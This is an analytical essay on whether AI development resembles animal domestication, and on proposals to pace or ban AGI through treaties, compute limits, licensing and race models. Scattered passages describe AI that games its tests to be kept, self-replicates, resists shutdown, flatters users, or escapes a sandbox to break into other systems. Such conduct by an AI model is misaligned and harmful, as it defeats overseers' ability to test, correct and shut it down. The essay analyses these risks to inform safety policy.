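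Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. In each generation, he and his team tested hundreds of foxes and scored how they reacted to people. According to the biologist Lee Dugatkin, they bred the next generation from the tamest 10 per cent, using the tameness score as the only criterion. By the sixth generation, a few foxes licked the experimenters' hands. These "elite" foxes made up 2 per cent of that generation. By 2017 their share was about 70 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

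A standard formula, the breeder's equation, gives the conditions for such rapid change:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average of their own generation. The heritability, h², is the share of that advantage their offspring inherit. Suppose foxes average 3 on a ten-point tameness scale, the breeder picks parents that average 6, and heritability is 0.35. The next generation will average 3 + 0.35 × 3, or about 4. AI developers have an advantage because an exact copy of a model inherits everything, but they need to measure the right trait. If they can't tell a tame system from one that only seems tame, S for real tameness may be close to zero, and breeding will not improve it.

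The fox experiment has drawn serious criticism. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) point out in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that Belyaev's foxes were not wild. They descended from foxes that farmers on Prince Edward Island, in Canada, had bred in captivity since the 1880s. Those farm foxes were unusually friendly, and a photograph from 1922 shows a farmer holding one in his arms. Belyaev also favoured calm animals when he chose his first foxes. When he later tried to breed wild river otters, few reproduced in captivity, and he gave up.

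Lord and colleagues also found that several of the physical traits had appeared on the Canadian farms before the experiment began. They doubt that selecting for tameness produces a general package of changes. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but argues that their criteria for the package are too strict.

Lord and colleagues still agree that the selected foxes differ from unselected ones in heritable ways that affect their behaviour. The result that matters most for AI also stands: people can make a population much tamer within a few generations if it already contains some tame animals. Language models may resemble the farm foxes more than the otters in this respect, because they learn from human writing, which includes a great deal of helpful and cooperative behaviour as well as plenty of the opposite.

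### Competition between breeders

Hendrycks could accept the evidence from dogs and foxes and still say that commercial breeders of AI will cut corners on safety. Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries that became safer while companies competed. Airlines advertise their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly, because frightened passengers go elsewhere. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths for the electricity it produces, although critics predicted that competition would erode safety at power stations.

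Aviation and nuclear power both depend heavily on rules set by strict national and international regulators. They are good evidence that competition doesn't have to make a technology dangerous, but weaker evidence that competition alone would have made it safe. An airline also can't hide a crash, whereas a customer may never learn that an AI system gave bad advice.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. It has far more uses, so people can't list in advance all the ways it might fail, and its makers understand much less about how it works. But they don't think either problem would favour selfishness. A system with many uses has to satisfy many customers, testers and regulators, and each of them can reject it for misbehaving.

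*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nothing in the way people select and train AI would give it a desire to dominate, and that the more likely fault is sycophancy, a habit of pleasing users by agreeing with them. People with unrealistic beliefs could become more extreme because their AI keeps confirming those beliefs. This would be a failure of breeding even though people still controlled which systems they copied, because they would be rewarding agreement instead of what they need.

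### What breeders can get wrong

People have bred fighting dogs for aggression, and the Novosibirsk institute later succeeded in breeding a second line of foxes to be hostile to humans. An army could do the same with AI by keeping whichever systems are deadliest. Boudry and Friederich would still call these systems domesticated, because people would control their reproduction, but they warn against treating "domesticated" as another word for "safe". A weapon that obeys its owner is less dangerous to that owner but can be more dangerous to everybody else.

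Breeders also make mistakes because they see only the traits they look for. The Lenape potato, which American growers received in 1967, made excellent crisps but turned out to contain dangerous amounts of a natural toxin, and its developers withdrew it three years later. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge such risks and say that early breeders were "mostly fumbling in the dark", since they knew nothing about DNA. They think AI developers may be returning to the older method of trying things and keeping what works. That method was tolerable with potatoes because growers could stop planting them. With an AI system, it would be tolerable only if people noticed the fault in time and could still withdraw every copy.

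The comparison is weakest because an AI might understand how people are selecting it. The foxes didn't know that an experimenter was scoring them or why, but a sufficiently capable AI might know both, and might behave well in tests so that people would keep it. Researchers call this kind of self-knowledge situational awareness. Boudry and Friederich expect companies to build systems that have it because they will be more useful.

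They reply that a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if deceptive systems became a little more selfish in each of many generations without developers ever correcting them. They know of no good reason to expect this.

The first reply is partly right, but selection can reward concealment without any selfish motive. Ofria's digital organisms had no intentions, yet they evolved to get past his test. But they reproduced on their own outside the test, which today's AI models don't normally do. The second reply narrows what people can blame on evolution, but gives less reason to think the danger is small. Boudry and Friederich admit that if a deceptive AI caused a catastrophe, knowing that natural selection wasn't the cause would be little comfort.

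### AI systems that go feral

An animal goes feral when it escapes and chooses its own mates again. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the AI equivalent could be a grave danger. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision, and the copies varied and competed for computing power or money, selection would favour the copies that survived best, regardless of what people wanted. The systems might eventually resist attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. The process would then be less Darwinian, but people would still not control it.

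Even for animals, researchers dispute whether domestication requires human control over reproduction. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and proposes calling a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside environments that people create. House sparrows qualify, though nobody breeds them. An AI that copied itself without permission would also qualify, as long as it needed data centres, so being domestic in this sense doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Free-living pigs cause an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States.

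Street dogs are a more hopeful example. A reader of Boudry commented, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from domesticated animals. An escaped AI might likewise keep much of its trained behavior at first. How long this lasted would depend on how quickly its copies changed and whether being helpful still benefited it.

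Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases them. He doesn't expect this to end civilisation, and compares such systems to computer viruses. Hackers have released viruses for decades, some of which alter their own code to evade detection, but defenders have always caught up before a virus infected every computer. Boudry expects a similar contest with feral AI, with people using obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

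The record with computer viruses is only partly reassuring. Most don't mutate, so defenders have had little experience with programs that evolve. Viruses also can't think of new ways around a defence. Even so, NotPetya caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. Some parasites do wipe out their hosts, and one fungal disease has driven an estimated 90 species of amphibians extinct. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies with them, but a feral AI would face that limit only while it needed people to keep its machines running.

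### The exchange of July 2026

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had criticised the analogy with domestication in their paper on evolvable AI that April. Boudry condensed his answer into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in July. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought the three had overstated how close it was.

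Boudry gives his reasons in the longer essay behind the letter. Müller and colleagues think the development of AI models that anyone can download and modify looks more like ecology than breeding, because so many people shape which versions spread. Boudry replies that medieval farmers also bred crops and dogs without a central plan. Having many breeders with different tastes might even make it less likely that all AI systems end up with the same bad trait. He also counts it as breeding when people choose AI for its ability to keep users hooked or to attack others. He says the harm would be real but would come from human intentions, as it does with cigarettes.

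He also disputes one of their examples, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the most successful produce further versions. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine the agents' success, which makes the process closer to breeding corn.

The main disagreement is over whether selecting AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Breeders chose animals for traits such as milk or wool, which didn't affect whether people could control them, but developers select AI for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that this could make systems better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry replies that people have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making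 them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, while many AI agents can write code and use the internet, so the example is weak evidence that those agents will stay controllable as they improve.

If ability and controllability do conflict, breeding becomes harder. Suppose a developer wants a model in the top tenth of candidates on both traits. If the traits are unrelated, 1 candidate in 100 will qualify. If more able models tend to be less controllable, fewer will, and a company in a hurry may settle for a model that is able but harder to control.

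Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) published *Reply to Boudry* on 2 July. They appealed to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argued that people should prepare for the worst that experts consider possible, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

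They also argued that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model makes no serious mistake in 10,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At 100 million uses a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 serious mistakes daily.

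Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They said this was not yet a result of evolution but could allow AI to move from breeding to an ecosystem.

In a further blog post, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle counts the harm a technology might do but neglects the harm of going without it. He blames the principle for opposition to nuclear power, which led people to burn more fossil fuel, though he accepts a narrower version against catastrophes. He also defends judging AI systems by their behaviour, because dog breeders have always judged dogs this way. They have, but a dog breeder's worst mistake affects far fewer people than an AI developer's could.

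A reader of the post raised a more immediate problem, which is that OpenAI's agents had recently, without human help, escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is hard to reconcile with Boudry's statement that AI has been under "total domestication" throughout its history. Still, a single escape does not create a lineage that changes over many generations. Boudry and his opponents also agree on at least one important rule, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

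Rana and Singh wrote to the same journal on 10 July to ask how anyone would know when such rules should apply. They want developers to check whether an AI system and the software around it have five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can vary, for instance by rewriting itself or merging with other models.
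- Something favours some versions over others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- It can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or an organisation's systems.

A coding assistant that saves its own notes and edits its own tools might have every property except the first. Under their proposal, its developer would have to record how each version descended from earlier ones. The developer would also have to ensure that the assistant couldn't rent computing power or deploy itself, that people could revoke any version, and that the assistant passed shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions.

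This would let an inspector tell breeding from an ecosystem. But most of the proposed limits are simple prohibitions, and Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or persistence is too much. The system also relies on developers to keep honest records, and someone running a downloaded model privately could ignore all of it.

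## The view that people can set the pace and direction of AGI

Boudry and his critics agree that people should ban AI agents that copy themselves, but such a ban works only if governments pass it and companies obey it. Many researchers, executives and campaigners think people can cooperate on a much larger scale to decide how fast AGI arrives, what kind of system it is, or whether anyone builds it. Their proposals range from extra money for protective technologies to a worldwide ban that armies would help enforce.

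### Banning superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, call for the strictest limits on AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can't choose what goals an AI will have, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would kill everyone in pursuing almost any goal. If they are right, nobody gains by building one first.

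They want a treaty that requires owners of advanced chips to keep them where inspectors can monitor them, and they suggest a threshold as low as eight of the best 2024 chips. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training methods, because these would let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips. If a country built a secret data centre anyway, the others would have to be willing to destroy it, even if that country had nuclear weapons.

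In November 2025, researchers at the institute published a draft treaty that would forbid training any model with more than 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about twenty times that amount. Whether such a strict limit is reasonable depends mostly on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 95 per cent can accept a serious risk of war to prevent extinction, but someone who puts it at 2 per cent probably can't.

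The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, asks for less. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The statement doesn't specify who would judge either condition or how anyone would catch a company that broke the ban. Leaving this out probably helped it attract signatories as far apart as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The ban would also permit AGI at roughly the human level, but stopping there may be hard if such a system can do AI research.

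### Building tools instead of AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes stopping earlier, at AGI itself. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks systems with only one or two of these properties can remain tools. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but narrow, and it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A general system that answers questions but can't act by itself lacks autonomy. Aguirre expects such tools to bring most of what people want from AI, though he accepts that cures for diseases would take longer without AGI.

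He wants governments to enforce this with four measures:

- Developers would report how much computing they use to train and run large models, starting at 10^25 operations.
- No model could use more than 10^27 operations in total, or run faster than 10^20 operations a second.
- Companies that build systems with all three properties would pay for any harm without anyone having to prove negligence, and executives could be personally liable. Weak, narrow or passive systems would be exempt.
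- Developers would need licences. For the most capable systems, they would have to show before building them that people could control them, with numbers for the chance of failure.

Aguirre intends the limits on computing to prevent superintelligence. He calls them too blunt to stop AGI unless governments set them very low, so he relies on liability and licensing to stop it.

The weak point is that the three properties are hard to separate. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. A general model that answers questions well can become an agent once someone connects it to a browser and lets it act on its own answers. Companies now sell such agents, so a strict limit on autonomy would take away products customers already pay for.

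### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government, in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

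The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) describes its wording as careful and slightly vague. A government could grant the whole request without slowing AI development. But the letter clearly claims that nobody could currently slow the whole frontier, even if everyone wanted to, because the means to do so don't exist.

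*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps, each involving more parties than the last. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as banks sometimes do with supervisors, to check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In the meantime, Amodei would keep advanced chips from China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

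People proposed a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

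His second essay, in November, turns the steps into five principles for an American law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to accept embedded evaluators and assess risks whenever they start training a new model or using one internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. An agency would set capability thresholds that no model could pass without matching safety improvements, though the essay gives no values for them.

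The remaining principle is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A 90-day wait would allow at most about four such generations a year, however fast the AI worked, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. A company could try to get round the rule by making many improvements too small to count as "much more capable", or by describing ordinary research as safety work.

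Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts it will be strong enough. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses, and he thinks any company could meet the rules with a risk report that reveals little. He also reports that evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets.

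In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei making the proposal. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he notes that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow. A slowdown helps whoever is ahead when it begins, and Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. This is a good reason to have a public agency set the pace, as Amodei's proposed law would, but it doesn't show that the pace should stay as it is.

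Other executives have suggested different limits. Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers but do nothing about the danger Amodei worries about most, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could be. Regulators would find that gap in intelligence much harder to measure than a waiting period.

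### Speeding up protection

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, instead of slowing everything. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues set out the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022) and group protective technologies by how they reduce risk. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology itself less harmful, as tools for inspecting a model's internals might. Defensive technologies, such as software that finds and repairs security holes before attackers use them, limit the damage. Substitutes offer similar benefits with less danger, and Aguirre has this role in mind for tool AI.

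Governments and charities can do much of this by choosing which research to fund. They don't need to wait for rivals to agree, since a country that develops better vaccines is safer whatever its neighbours do. But many technologies both protect and endanger people. A program that finds security holes for a hospital can also find them for an attacker, so it matters a lot who gets access first.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he favours technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as air filters that remove viruses and software that people can prove is secure. In January 2025 he added a last resort in case defences prove too slow. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international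 bodies. The bodies could withhold these signatures to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One set of signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could stop only their rivals' chips.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, comes closest to leaving the pace of AI development alone. They reject technological determinism and think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to prepare by making society more resilient. If they are right, measures meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do more harm than good. Their advice is less helpful if AI starts to improve itself within a few years.

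### Deterrence between states

States might also restrain one another without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival nearing such dominance would sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing its data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to gain such dominance. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

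The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice. A state trying to stop a rival's AGI project would have to act before the danger became real, using intelligence about what was happening inside the rival's computers. It might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A state that feared sabotage could also hide its data centres or spread them out, which would make its rivals more nervous.

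Aguirre expects such threats to end badly. In a chapter of his essay, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he lists four ways a race can end: the racers stop, by agreement or by force; one wins and stops the others; they destroy one another's ability to race; or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks attacks on training runs and chip factories would continue until the parties could no longer race or no longer attack, which would probably mean a catastrophic war. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the prospect of such a war would keep everyone from starting one. If that deterrence worked, states would have a strong reason to negotiate, because inspections under a treaty would let them learn what they would otherwise need spies to find out.

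### What gives people leverage, and what weakens it

Most of the stricter proposals depend on controlling chips. Software is easy to copy and hide, but advanced AI chips are extremely hard to make. Aguirre notes that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch them, and that TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the great majority of the chips. A few companies, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. A government that could influence these firms could control much of the world's supply.

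The chips could also help to enforce a rule. Each could hold a secret key for signing messages, and a regulator could estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be less than 300 kilometres away. Other features could stop a chip from connecting to unapproved chips, or switch it off unless someone renewed its licence.

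Control over computing power becomes less effective as software improves. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models improved at the same rate, they would need almost 100 times less computing for the same performance after five years. A government would then have to lower its limit from 10^27 operations to about 10^25 to block the same systems, and he admits that a limit wouldn't stay useful for long at that rate. Smugglers can also move chips, many chips are already in use, and China is trying hard to make its own. Keeping chips from China gives it another reason to do so.

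Data centres for training frontier models are large and use as much electricity as a city, so satellites and power companies can find them. But finding a building doesn't reveal what its computers are doing. The same chips can train a model, run an existing one or recommend videos, and a developer could divide the work among several smaller sites. Inspectors would need access to the machines or to records cryptographically signed by the chips.

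The small number of leading laboratories makes an agreement easier to negotiate, and their employees have some power because they are hard to replace. But employees can leave to start new companies, and a rival can build on published weights or train a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement among rivals to slow product development resembles the deals the law forbids. This is one reason Amodei thinks such coordination needs government support.

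A law can bind companies that would never accept limits voluntarily, but legislatures are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes politics as moving much more slowly than AI. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. A company can also move its work to a country with weaker rules, which is why Aguirre thinks a ban on developing a technology has to be international.

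### When rivals would hold back

All of these levers work better if the rivals prefer to be careful. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled when rivals would prefer this. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

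A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds a rival winning. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Winning would then be worth about s − D to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore stays back if

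s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have and still win, so it chooses D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

When D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the second team could beat a completely safe leader with a safety level of 0.8. Winning that way is worth 0.8 to it, whereas losing is worth 0.5. It therefore cuts its precautions, the leader responds, and both keep cutting until the leader's safety level is 0.4. The second team would then have to drop to 0.2 to win, and winning at that level is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). Both teams stop cutting at that point, and the probability of disaster is 0.6.

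If e, which measures how much each side minds losing, is halved from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader's safety settles at 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.2. Doubling the lead, D, from 0.2 to 0.4 would have the same effect. This matters for Amodei's plan to negotiate with China while denying it chips. If the restrictions doubled America's lead but also doubled e, D/e would stay at 0.4 and the probability of disaster would not change.

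Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The table uses their formulas, with e = 0.5 and each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
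| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, each has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing, so the team gains 0.005. But it also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005. The team gains nothing overall, so both teams stay completely safe. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, teams that are close together have the most reason to do so.

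More teams make the race more dangerous in all three rows, but when teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough, extra teams reduce the danger. The risk also falls as skill matters more. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, so that cutting corners mattered less by comparison, the risk with two teams and public capabilities would fall from 42 to 23 per cent.

AI companies publish test scores and sell their systems, so the industry is closest to the last row. Embedded evaluators need not make matters worse by revealing more, because they mainly check safety, whereas the information in the model is about capability. Evaluators would also let companies make verifiable promises about safety, which the teams in the model can't do. The evaluators would still need to keep secret how close a company was to a breakthrough.

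### What the pessimistic results depend on

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too.

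Both views can be right, depending on how much each company minds its rival winning. Suppose each of two equal companies values its own safe AI at 1, its rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and an unsafe AI at 0. The AI is safe with probability 0.95 if both go slowly and 0.6 if either races, and a company that races alone always wins. With e = 0.5, going slowly together is worth about 0.71 to each company, while racing against a slow rival is worth 0.6, so each would go slowly if it trusted the other to do the same. With e = 0.9, going slowly together is worth only about 0.52, so racing is better. If e is below about 0.74, reliable inspection might be enough to keep both companies slow. Above that, they would also need a penalty for racing or a reward for going slowly.

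The case for regulation also depends on how close AGI is. *To Regulate or Not* (Han et al., 2020) models a race in which developers gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. If the race can be won soon, developers who ignore safety win and society can lose, so regulation may help. If winning will take a long time, under some conditions society would gain from more risk-taking and strict rules would do harm. Two people could therefore accept the same model but want opposite policies because one expects AGI in two years and the other in thirty.

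In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins, so a team far behind has no reason to gamble. Real projects also depend on luck, and a losing state might abandon its precautions because it has no other chance of winning. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study risky races between states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). If such gambling is common, a long lead protects people less than D/e suggests.

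The model also assumes that the teams know how dangerous their AI is. A team that underestimates the danger will take fewer precautions than it otherwise would, and executives who have invested billions may tend to underestimate it. On the other hand, the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down. If safety wins customers or recruits, as Amodei says it does for Anthropic, a company gives up less by being careful.

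Finally, the teams face no law. A government could fine any team that takes less than complete precautions. In the example with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the second team gains 0.3 of the value of a successful project by undercutting a completely safe leader, so a fine of that size would remove the temptation. If inspectors catch only half of the offenders, the fine has to be 0.6, and if they catch a quarter, it has to be 1.2, which is more than the whole prize. A company might be unable to pay that much, especially after a disaster, so where inspection is weak, it is safer to let regulators block a model beforehand than to rely on punishing its maker.

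## Whether intelligence has to arise through competition

Laws and treaties can restrain rival companies, but they would achieve much less if only competition could produce intelligence. Land believes something close to this, since he credits everything of value to ruthless selection. A milder version is that AGI will develop through a long struggle between rivals because human intelligence did. But rivalry may have mattered less in human evolution than this analogy implies, and machines may be able to learn by other means.

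### Rivals, fruit and the primate brain

Until the 1980s most scientists thought that intelligence evolved to solve physical problems, such as finding food and making tools. *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective* (Byrne, 2018) describes how this view changed. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey knew that captive monkeys were good at using experimenters' gadgets, but he saw no problems nearly as hard as these in their natural surroundings. In 1976 he proposed that the hard problem was living with one another. Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the idea in 1988 as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. If some animals get better at tricking their companions, the companions have to get better at spotting tricks, so brains can keep growing even when the physical environment stays the same.

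One of Byrne's examples is a young monkey who sees an adult eating something good. He screams, his mother, who outranks the adult, drives it off, and he gets the food. But Byrne stresses that the hypothesis also covers friendship, reconciliation and alliances, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that conflict alone made primates clever.

Byrne and Corp (2004), in *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates*, supported the hypothesis by linking deception to the size of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, object that the hypothesis doesn't explain group life, because animals whose companions mainly exploited them would have little reason to stay in close groups. Byrne himself no longer thinks the hypothesis can be the whole explanation. Great apes seem to understand other minds better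 than monkeys do, yet several monkey species live in larger groups. The apes differ from monkeys in their technical skill, for instance in preparing food that is hard to eat.

The main rival explanations are ecological and cultural. The ecological explanation is that large brains helped animals find and extract food. The cultural explanation is that large brains helped animals store and use knowledge, much of it learned from others. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a model of the cultural explanation.

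DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared how well diet and social life predict brain size in more than 140 primate species, whereas most older studies had covered fewer than 50. After allowing for body size and for the resemblance between related species, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but species in larger groups did not have larger brains. DeCasien (2017), in *Food for thought*, suggests that fruit takes more thought to find because it ripens in scattered places at different times. Fruit also provides more energy for running a brain.

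The study left out humans, and DeCasien doesn't rule out social pressures. It also measured brain size relative to body size, which Byrne considers a better guide to the burden a brain places on an animal than to what the brain can do. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 earlier analyses and found that social life was associated with the absolute size of the brain and neocortex, while diet was associated with relative brain size. The two sides may therefore have been partly explaining different things.

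A later analysis of 128 primate species, *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022), found that diet and social life both affected brain size. It allowed for the time a species needs to adapt to a new way of life. Species with more complex social systems had larger brains, but group size itself was not linked to larger brains. The results also suggest that diet mattered because eating leaves shrank brains, rather than because eating fruit enlarged them. A big gut may use energy the brain would need.

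### A simulation of human brain growth

Correlations can't show whether living in larger groups led animals to evolve large brains, since large brains might instead have let them live in larger groups. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, therefore simulated how human brain size evolved. In their model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her learn more skills, which bring in more energy, but it takes a lot of energy to grow and maintain. Selection acts on how she divides her energy at each age.

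She obtains energy by solving four kinds of problem: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. Leaving aside help from her mother, her chance of success is

c / (c + d)

where c is her competence and d is the difficulty. Suppose both are 1, so she succeeds half the time. If everyone's competence doubles, she finds food two thirds of the time, because nature has not become any harder and 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. Against a rival whose competence has also doubled, she still wins only half the time. She would gain by improving alone, so selection can push both rivals towards larger brains, but they then have to feed those brains on no more food than before.

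González-Forero and Gardner tried many mixtures of the four problems to find the one that produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best mixture was about 60 per cent individual problems against nature, 30 per cent cooperative problems and 10 per cent conflict between groups, with almost no conflict between individuals.

These percentages describe the problems people faced in the model, not how much each kind contributed to brain growth. In the best-fitting scenario, ecological problems made brains larger, while cooperation and conflict between groups made them smaller, because each individual could rely on a partner's skills. Conflict between individuals sometimes produced larger brains, but with smaller bodies than real people have. Too much conflict could stop brains and bodies from growing at all, because the effort was no longer worthwhile.

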